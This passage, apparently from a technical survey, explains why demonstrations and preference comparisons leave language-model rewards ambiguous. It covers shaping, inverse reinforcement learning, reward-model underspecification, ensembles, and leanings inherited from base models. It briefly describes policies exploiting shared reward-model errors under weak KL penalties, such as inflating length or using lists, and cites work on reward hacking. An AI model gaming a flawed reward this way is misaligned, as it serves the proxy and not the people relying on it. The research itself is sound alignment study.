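The usual behavioural model for text is the maximum-entropy model. It assumes that the demonstrator maximises the expected total reward plus the entropy of their choices, a measure of how random those choices are. A demonstrator of this kind writes better responses more often but sometimes writes worse ones. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a state $s$, meaning the reward and entropy that the demonstrator can still expect from there on, with $V = 0$ for a finished text. The probability of choosing token $a_t$ in state $s_t$ then satisfies

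$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If we add these equations along a whole response, the value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Only the value of the prompt is left:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = r(x,y) - V(x).$$

The reward of a response is therefore its log-probability plus a number that depends only on the prompt, which is the harmless shift that comparisons also leave open. If the demonstrator is twice as likely to write one response as another, its reward is higher by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. (These units assume that a point of entropy is worth a point of reward. A different weight would multiply every gap by the same number.)

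### What the full probabilities leave open

Suppose every response to some prompt consists of two tokens, "Yes" or "No" followed by a full stop or an exclamation mark. The demonstrator starts with "Yes" 80% of the time. After "Yes" they write a full stop 75% of the time, and after "No" they choose either mark equally often. Here are two sets of token rewards that produce exactly this behaviour:

| Response | Probability | Token rewards, version A | Token rewards, version B | Total in both |
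|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes. | 60% | −0.22, −0.29 | −2.22, +1.71 | −0.51 |
| Yes! | 20% | −0.22, −1.39 | −2.22, +0.61 | −1.61 |
| No. | 10% | −1.61, −0.69 | −1.61, −0.69 | −2.30 |
| No! | 10% | −1.61, −0.69 | −1.61, −0.69 | −2.30 |

Version A uses each token's log-probability as its reward. Version B subtracts 2 points from the reward for "Yes" and adds them to the reward for whichever token follows. In version B, "Yes" has a lower reward than "No", but the demonstrator still writes it four times as often because the higher reward on the next token makes up for the difference. No amount of data from this demonstrator could tell the two versions apart.

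The change from A to B is an example of potential shaping. One assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and adds to each token's reward the change in potential that the token brings about:

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

In the table, $\Phi$ is −2 after "Yes" and 0 everywhere else. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states, where a learner loses on the way down whatever it gained by climbing. The paper credits Ng, Harada and Russell with proving in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are best. If finished texts have potential zero, the changes in potential along a response all cancel except for the potential of the prompt.

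Skalse and Abate prove that no other ambiguity remains if the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model and we know all of the demonstrator's action probabilities. Their theorem also allows changes to the reward that matter only when an action can lead to several states, but these don't affect text, where adding a token has just one result. They conclude that the remaining ambiguity causes no problems if the behavioural model is correct and the developer uses the reward in the setting where it was learned.

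Even a small change of setting can change which answer scores higher. Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, for example by counting each token's reward at 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Suppose the potential after "Yes" is −20 instead of −2. Without discounting, the total scores stay the same. With a discount of 0.9, "Yes" loses 20 points and the next token gains back only 18, so "Yes." scores −2.48 and falls behind "No." at −2.23. Skalse and Abate prove that no method that leaves shaping undetermined can guarantee the best policy once the discount changes. They prove the same for a change in how actions lead to new states, which could happen if the user's replies follow a different pattern from those in the data.

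The inferred reward depends even more on the behavioural model. If the demonstrator always wrote the single best response, we would only see "Yes." and could not rank the other three. Assuming a different kind of randomness can even reverse the ranking. Rafailov and Hejna's derivation replaces the entropy term with the KL penalty, so the reward of a response becomes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the demonstrator to its probability under a reference model. Suppose the reference model writes "Yes." 75% of the time, "Yes!" 5%, and each of the others 10%. The rewards are then −0.22 for "Yes.", 1.39 for "Yes!" and 0 for the rest, so the response that was best under the maximum-entropy model is now the worst. The KL assumption is right for a language model that developers trained with a KL penalty from that reference, but it is a guess for a person, who had no reference model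 to start from.

People also write things out of habit. If a writer opens every answer with "Great question!", the maximum-entropy model assigns the phrase a high reward, and more samples from the same writer will reinforce that estimate. This is the equivalent of labelling bias. Skalse and Abate prove that the maximum-entropy model still ranks policies correctly even if we misjudge how much weight the demonstrator puts on entropy, but this guarantee doesn't extend to any other kind of error.

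### One token out of 100,000

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator's probabilities are known, but real data contain only the demonstrator's choices. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100,000 demonstrations, a dataset of ordinary size. If each were 200 tokens long, they would contain 20 million positions at which the writer chose a token. Hardly any position occurs twice, because the prompts differ and texts diverge quickly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the data show one choice at each position and give no direct information about the other 99,999. That leaves about two trillion branches of the tree that no demonstrator followed, each with its own continuations.

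*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes two extreme rewards that fit any set of demonstrations. One gives everything the same reward, so the demonstrations are as good as any other behaviour. The other gives the same reward to every demonstrated action and zero to all others. On text, the two rewards differ for nearly every response a model could write. Unlike the differences due to shaping, this difference doesn't cancel when we add up the rewards for a response's tokens, and adding a constant for each prompt cannot remove it.

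Ordinary training on demonstrations does not avoid the problem. Li and colleagues prove that it is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, provided that there is no discount and no additional penalty on the reward. The model's scores for the next token imply a reward for each token. At each position, a training step raises the score of the token the writer chose and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. The most plausible alternatives therefore lose the most, including any that would have been just as good. If the writer put "sorry" where "sad" would have worked equally well, this demonstration lowers the score of "sad". Other demonstrations that use "sad" in similar places may correct the imbalance, but only because the model's inductive bias makes it generalize from one place to another.

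### Choosing what to contrast with the demonstrations

A method that learns a usable reward from demonstrations alone has to choose other text that the demonstrations should score above. The maximum-entropy approach uses text from the policy it is training. It looks for a reward that is high on the demonstrations and low on the policy's current text, trains the policy to increase that reward, and repeats both steps. The process settles when the policy writes each text as often as the demonstrator does.

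Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) turns the same idea into comparisons. It pairs each demonstration with the model's own response to the same prompt and counts the demonstration as the winner. Early in training this is usually fair. But if the model writes an equally good letter of condolence in different words, SPIN still counts that letter as the loser. These errors are systematic, because the demonstration always wins. Good text that neither the demonstrator nor the model has written is never compared.

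Li and colleagues used a different contrast. Each token's reward was its log-probability under the model fully trained on demonstrations, minus its log-probability under a copy saved halfway through that training. The idea is that whatever became more likely in the second half is what the model still had to learn from the demonstrations. They then trained the full model further on this reward, using the same prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o preferred the new model's answer to that of the model trained only on demonstrations, on three sets of test prompts.

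| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 55.2 | 53.3 | 53.0 |
| Contrast with the half-trained copy | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Log-probability with no contrast | 49.8 | 46.4 | 46.0 |

All three rows started from the same 100,000 demonstrations. SPIN also uses a different training algorithm, so its contrast may not explain its lower figures. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because only the reward changed. A log-probability is never above zero, so each additional token generally lowers the total, and a policy can raise it by stopping early. The maximum-entropy model offsets this with its entropy term, which favours long answers because there are many more ways to write them. Training that weakens or drops that term favours short answers, whether or not the demonstrator preferred them.

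Results also varied with when the copy was saved. On all four models Li and colleagues tried, they were best with a copy from about the middle of training and worse with an earlier or later one, but the demonstrations don't determine which copy to use.

### Recovering a reward that researchers already know

Researchers can't check an inferred reward against the true one when the demonstrators are human writers, but they can when the demonstrator is a language model they trained on a known reward. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this with two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then treated its outputs as demonstrations, contrasted them with the model's outputs before this training, and fitted a new reward model to the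 difference. They trained only a single linear layer of this reward model, on top of the earlier model's internal representation of the text.

The reconstructed reward models classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the original reward had cut the smaller model's rate of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and using the reconstructed reward instead cut it to 6.2%. The larger model's rate changed little with either reward, falling from 23.7% to 22.2% with the original and 22.3% with the reconstruction.

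In a simpler trial in the same work, Joselowitz and colleagues tested how much the contrast contributes, using short sentences that ended in either a toxic or a harmless adjective. Without toxic examples, 64% of the sentences that the reward model picked out were correct. This rose to 74% as they added toxic examples. Adding more harmless examples while holding the number of toxic ones fixed made the result worse.

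To study ambiguity, Joselowitz and colleagues saved the smaller model's reward model after each of 60 passes of training. Eight of the 60 versions classified about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.80. F1 measures accuracy, counting both missed cases and false alarms. Yet some of the eight gave strongly negative scores to toxic sentences, while others gave strongly positive scores to harmless ones. They see this as an advantage, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task.

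It is weak evidence of harmful ambiguity, though. Adding the same constant to every score does no harm, but it can turn a reward model that punishes toxic text into one that rewards harmless text. The 60 versions also came from one training run, so they don't show how far independent runs would diverge. The ambiguity would matter if the eight gave different rankings of the sentences within each group, but the average scores can't show whether they did.

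Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, compared a recovered reward with the true one using a measure that removes such shifts and differences of scale. They again trained models to avoid toxic text, and for each model they collected 20,000 pairs of responses, one from before the training and one from after. Their method gives extra weight to "failures", pairs that the reward model currently gets wrong or scores nearly equally. A second component of the reward model learns only from these pairs and must separate the two scores by a larger margin.

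Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter requirement shrinks the set of rewards that fit, but unless something limits the size of the weights, it mostly removes small-scale copies of rewards that remain in the set. For example, a reward might rank every pair correctly but separate one difficult pair by only 0.1, when the requirement is a gap of at least 1. Multiplying the whole reward by ten meets the requirement without changing any ranking. If the weights are limited, the requirement can also remove the true reward, since two responses may really be almost equally good.

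The results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model fit this reading. In two of the variants, toxicity labels helped identify the failures, while the others had only the pairs.

| Method | Toxicity labels | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | No | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | No | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin | Yes | 0.749 | 0.669 |
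| Failure-aware, maximum entropy | Yes | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin | No | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy | No | 0.802 | 0.822 |

Without labels, the failure-aware method classified better than the standard ones, but its recovered reward was further from the true one. Forcing a wide gap between responses that the true reward scores almost equally would produce both results. (According to the paper's discussion, the version without labels had the smallest distance, but the paper's table contradicts this.) The recovered reward came closer to the true one only when the method had labels, which add information beyond the demonstrations.

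The method was still useful for the task itself. When Patel and colleagues trained a new model on the rewards it recovered, about 6% of the model's outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for a standard recovered reward and 4% for the true one. They also varied how many of the pairs contrasted a toxic response with a harmless one. When few pairs did, every method recovered the reward poorly, and the failure-aware method did no better than the others or slightly worse. A pair of harmless responses provides little information about a reward for avoiding toxicity, even if a method focuses on such pairs.

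### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues keep the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, rather than picking one at the start, and use differences between demonstrators to narrow that set. They assume a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. A reward stays in the set only if every demonstrator is within their limit under that reward. Adding a demonstrator can therefore only shrink the set or leave it unchanged, and if the limits are correct, the set always contains the true reward.

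This can work even if no demonstrator is close to perfect. In one test, demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each knew only one shortcut. Kim and colleagues scored the truly best route under the learned reward and measured how far it fell short of the highest-scoring route, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method favors rewards that explain frequent behavior, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past any given shortcut.

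The language test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and arithmetic problems whose solutions use up to five tools, such as "add" or "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues checked whether the trained model scored a fully correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. It did in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

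The set of fitting rewards is still very large. A constant reward makes every demonstrator optimal, so it satisfies any limit on how far they fall short, and adding demonstrators never rules it out. The paper's theorems show when the set shrinks to the one an ideal demonstrator would leave, but that set also contains the constant reward. Kim and colleagues therefore need another rule to choose a reward, and they take the one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline known to be bad. In the arithmetic test, the baseline was a solution with "unknown" in place of every tool, the same word the demonstrators used when they didn't know. Comparing against it therefore showed which parts of the demonstrations to distrust, and this information contributed to the gain over the maximum-entropy method, along with the intersection of the sets.

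They also propose a penalty that makes every undemonstrated action worse than the best action by at least a fixed margin. The grid has only 2,000 combinations of square and action, so 20 demonstrators can cover many of the worthwhile ones. In the tree of texts, a new letter of condolence leaves every demonstrated path within a few words, and from there on the penalty applies to each token, however tactful the letter is.

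## Same comparisons, different pretrained models

If a set of comparisons determined the reward, reward models trained on it from different pretrained models would give every text the same score, up to a constant for each prompt. Researchers can test this by keeping the comparisons fixed and changing the pretrained model. The labels are then identical, including any errors, so they alone can't explain why the resulting reward models differ.

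### Twenty-five reward models from one dataset

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran an early version of this test on small models. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The five runs at each size differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each pretrained model on the same feedback five times, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

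Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing a conversation helpfully, used comparisons. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from a policy and selected the one each reward model scored highest, a procedure called best-of-16. The last two columns show how often two reward models gave their highest score to the same response.

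| Task and model size | Held-out accuracy (± standard deviation) | Same pick, shared pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
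| Dialogue, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

The reward models agreed on the best response much more often than the 6% expected from random picks, so they had learned a lot in common. But in every row of the table, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it reliably produces models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. This is a weaker condition than a failure of identifiability, because the ambiguity is what remains after training in a particular way on a finite dataset, and unlimited comparisons might still determine the reward.

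Two reward models can pick different responses that are equally good, so their scores are more informative than whether their picks match. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Reward models with the same pretraining gave those picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The improvement over a random summary was therefore about three quarters as large under models with different pretraining as under the picking model. Some shortfall is inevitable, because picking the highest of 64 scores favours summaries that the picking model overrates. The further drop from 2.63 to 2.35 means that some of those errors come from the pretraining run.

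Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies on the rewards. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt and checked whether pairs of reward models ranked them alike. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and they were least similar between models with different pretraining.

### What ensembles fix and what they miss

Combining several reward models into an ensemble should cancel out some of their errors if the models make different ones. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, either from five pretraining runs or from one pretraining run and five fine-tuning seeds.

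The otherwise harmless shift $c(x)$, which comparisons leave undetermined, causes a problem when taking the minimum score across an ensemble. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', the minimum is always that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its picks beat the untrained policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the comparisons, also preferred the results of ensembles to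 those of single models.

Ensembles also reduced the damage from a weak KL penalty, but didn't prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues cut the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 on the summary task, using the smallest reward models. The larger model's average score for the resulting summaries fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with an ensemble of models from different pretraining runs.

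A standard formula shows why adding members doesn't solve this. Suppose each of $k$ reward models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 60% of a single model's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 50.5%. Disagreement among the members doesn't reveal the shared error that remains. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) says that disagreement among evaluators in general is informative about the errors specific to each one, but not about an error they all share.

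Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors shared by reward models in an ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training on an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists, and three of the five members had the same effect when used alone. In the summarization task, the policy's summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, every member pushed the policy towards short summaries with few numbers.

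Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Disagreement between reward models is therefore good evidence that the data left the reward ambiguous, but agreement is only weak evidence that it didn't. The five T5 models had the same architecture and learned from samples of the same text, so they shared a lot of inductive bias.

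### Scoring every one-word answer

Public reward models start from language models that different companies trained on different text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these reward models using exhaustive token search, which scores every possible one-token response to a prompt. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and Gemma 2 has about 256,000, few enough for a reward model to score them all. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

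One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest to "freedom". The lowest-scoring items differed even more. The Gemma-based model's were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, quantified this observation. They used a psychologists' dictionary of words for agency (individual goals and abilities, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships with others, such as "love" and "family"). Ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

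On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts. The effect was medium-sized. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones.

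Without the reversal on negative prompts, the difference might reflect only which words a model scores highly in general. On a second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, Llama-based models ranked words for authority higher than Gemma-based models did both as the best thing and as the worst thing, which doesn't look like a preference for authority. In 2025, Christian and colleagues had already found that most of the ten models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. They suggested that word frequency might be influencing the reward through pretraining.

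The ten public models are also poorly suited to isolating the effect of the base model, because base model, size and leaderboard rank vary together. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The three large models also ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. In the 2025 study's regression predicting how similar two models' token rankings were, closeness on the leaderboard had a coefficient of 0.69, and a shared base model had a coefficient of only 0.05. The regression can't cleanly separate the effects of base model, size and leaderboard rank.

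### The same lean before any reward training

If the lean comes from the base models, it should be visible before reward training starts. Christian and colleagues calculated the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B would each answer the same prompts with each of 82 nouns from the dictionary. Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did and communion words lower, and both differences reversed on the negative prompts. This held for the instruction-tuned versions, from which the reward models start, and also for the purely pretrained versions, so the companies' own feedback training can't be the only source of the lean.

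They then looked for the largest differences across the whole shared vocabulary, without a dictionary. The obvious measure is the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probabilities under the two models, which can also be read as a reward that would turn one model into the other. But this ratio is often most extreme for junk. If one model gives a token a probability of $10^{-9}$ and the other $10^{-15}$, the log ratio is 13.8, although neither model would ever write the token. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

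$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The junk token now scores about $7 \times 10^{-9}$, while a word with a probability of 10% in one model and 40% in the other scores 0.35. To test the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words for authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, those words had the ten highest scores.

In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the token most characteristic of Llama was "Freedom" and the token most characteristic of Gemma, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. Random seeds would not easily explain such a consistent result.

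These results show that the two leans match, but not how one becomes the other. Presumably the internal features that make "freedom" a likely answer in Llama also make it easy for reward training to score the word highly. That would be an example of similarity edges from pretraining carrying rewards from judged texts to unjudged ones. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

### Identical data, different starting models

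To rule out differences in data and training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. One pair learned from about 77,000 comparisons in a Skywork dataset. Other pairs learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons in a separate dataset, Unified Feedback. Every run went through its data twice.

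In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models' rankings was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised communion words such as "families". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through the roughly 9,600 training steps. The models were still seeing new comparisons at that point, because one pass through the data takes about 4,800 steps at 16 comparisons per step.

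On Unified Feedback, the final gap was smaller for larger datasets and had nearly closed at 106,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues conclude that removing the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

The same amount of data did not remove the difference for a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B from the Chinese company Alibaba. The reward model built on it favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its lean did not weaken during the Skywork run and may have grown slightly. After 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, it still differed from the others.

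The largest dataset in the study also left a large gap, but this result is harder to interpret. It comes from two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, whose developers trained them on a mixture of 632,000 comparisons and then on Skywork data. They kept the part of the base model that predicts words and added a loss term to preserve its ability to write. Christian and colleagues caution that this regularisation may also have preserved the base model's leanings. The result therefore doesn't show that 632,000 comparisons are too few for ordinary training.

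### A shortage of data or a gap in the data

A difference that shrinks as comparisons accumulate is at least partly a finite-sample effect. If it would vanish with unlimited data, the reward is identifiable in this respect, and the base model acts like an initial guess that the data gradually override. If it would level off above zero, the comparisons leave some direction of the reward untested. The Unified Feedback runs suggest that the difference would vanish, and the Skywork run suggests that it would level off.

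In the example with quality and length, training never changes the difference between the two weights when the features always differ by equal amounts. A model that starts at $(0.3, -0.3)$ ends at $(0.8, 0.2)$, and one that starts at $(-0.3, 0.3)$ ends at $(0.2, 0.8)$. Both fit the comparisons perfectly, so we can't use the comparisons to tell them apart.

Now suppose the features have a correlation of 0.95. The comparisons have 39 times as much variance in the direction of the sum of the weights as in the direction of their difference, since $1.95/0.05 = 39$, so gradient descent corrects errors in the sum roughly 39 times as fast. By the time it has removed 98% of the initial error in the sum, it has removed only about 10% of the error in the difference. The gap between two models would therefore shrink quickly and then appear to level off, even though unlimited data and enough training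 would close it. This could explain the plateau on Skywork data.

Because each Unified Feedback run went through its data twice, the run with 106,000 comparisons also had about eight times as many training steps as the run with 13,000. The smaller gap could come from the extra steps, the extra information or both. The long plateau on Skywork data suggests that extra steps alone are not enough, but the two datasets differ in other ways.

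Random variation may also contribute to the gap between Llama and Gemma. The published training curve follows one pair of runs on one prompt, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results show how much the random seed can affect the outcome. Sharing a base model doesn't remove this variation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten separate reward output layers to one Gemma 2B model, and their rewards still differed substantially, by more than constant shifts. Repeating the runs at each dataset size would show how much of the gap exceeds random variation.

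One-word answers are also unusual text. Preference datasets consist mainly of longer responses, so the comparisons provide little information about how to score single words, and the base model has the most room to influence those scores. This makes the method sensitive, but it may exaggerate the base model's influence on ordinary responses. In 2025, Christian and colleagues also used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring responses of several tokens. They found similar patterns, though the responses were still much shorter than ordinary answers. The question of what the greatest thing ever is also has no correct answer, so a reward model that ranks "freedom" above "love" is not clearly wrong.

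### Longer answers with a known ranking

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested reward models on full-length responses, most of which can be checked. On most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They started from different language models and trained reward models on two combined datasets, with about 350,000 comparisons in all. The table shows the best reward model from each of two starting models.

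| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| Following precise instructions | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 61.7 | 71.6 |
| Safety | 89.6 | 79.8 |
| Staying on topic | 90.7 | 81.4 |
| Treating equally good answers alike | 76.4 | 87.6 |
| Average | 72.8 | 73.3 |

The averages differ by half a point, but four of the six parts differ by 9 to 11 points, two in favor of each model. The mathematics set has only 183 prompts, so its gap amounts to about 18 questions. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and reward models built on them seem to benefit. A developer who compared only the averages would be unlikely to notice that the choice of starting model also determines whether the reward is more reliable on mathematics or on safety.

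This is partly a difference in competence. A reward model that can't follow a proof will misjudge it even if the comparisons rank every proof correctly, so the base model affects what the reward model can recognise as well as how it fills gaps in the data. More comparisons may not remove such differences. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined reward models that Liu and colleagues had trained on different base models with the same pipeline, built around their 26 million curated pairs. They appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers and checked whether the reward models favoured high confidence when those models could identify the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the model based on Llama 8B and 0.18 for the one based on Qwen 8B.

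The best reward model can also depend on the policy. Malik and colleagues took a version of Tülu 3 8B that had learned only from demonstrations and trained it with reinforcement learning against each of 17 reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Most of the reward models built on Tülu 3 raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7, and the exceptions had poor benchmark scores or different training prompts. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on the benchmark but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. The same three did best when they were used only to pick among 16 finished responses.

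Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the same pretrained Llama model, so this mismatch must come from differences in their later training, either directly or through the kind of text they learned to produce. "Starting model" is therefore a more accurate name for the cause than "pretraining", even though Christian and colleagues traced the lean towards agency or communion to pretraining.

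### A lean towards familiar text

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to favour outputs from their own base model. They collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models based on Tülu, Llama and Qwen rank the eight responses to each prompt. They used ranks because reward models score on different scales. Every reward model ranked the same responses, so the comparison works even if some responses were better than others. If Qwen's answers were better, all three groups should have ranked them higher.

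Each group ranked its own family's responses slightly higher than the other groups did. The difference was statistically significant, and it remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. The data also had an effect, since reward models trained on Tülu's preference data, which includes responses written by Tülu, favoured Tülu's responses more strongly than models trained on Skywork data did.

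Such a lean may partly reflect a shared idea of what a good answer is, or the fact that familiar text is easier to judge. Studies of language models prompted to act as judges have had mixed results. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable advantage for a judge's own text. Among the earlier results it reviews, one study of 20 judges on equally good pairs found that eight favoured their own text and nine disfavoured it. Another reported an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for text from the judge's model family. A third found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. These results may not apply to reward models, which learn from comparisons, because prompted judges usually don't.

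Fein and colleagues measured familiarity in reward models more directly. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more probable a response was under that model than under the typical other model. They then correlated this difference with the reward across 4,800 responses. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. Some were positive and some negative, so a reward model may either reward or penalise a familiar style.

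Even a small lean towards the starting model's own text can add up when the policy comes from the same model, because the KL penalty already favours that text. Suppose the learned reward is the true quality plus $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the lean. The formula for the best policy then becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{\,\text{quality}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

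With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the exponent is 1.5. If three equally good responses start with probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%, training moves them to 40%, 55% and 5%. The rarest response loses half its probability, although no labeller judged it worse.

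## How one comparison changes the score of text nobody compared

Because a reward model computes every score from shared parameters, a training step on one comparison also changes the scores of texts that nobody compared. Which scores rise and which fall depends on how the base model represents the texts and how the reward model turns that representation into a score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived these changes for two common kinds of reward model.

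### Explicit and implicit reward models

An explicit reward model is the kind described so far. A linear head, which is a list of weights $u$, turns the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, $h(x,y)$, into a score:

$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h(x,y) \rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

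An implicit reward model has no head. Its score measures how much more probable the response has become since training began:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

DPO trains a model of this kind. If we take the formula for the best policy and solve it for $r$, we get the same expression plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. This extra term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

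Developers can train explicit and implicit reward models from the same base model, on the same comparisons and with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so any difference in how they generalise must come from inductive bias. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already found such a difference. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

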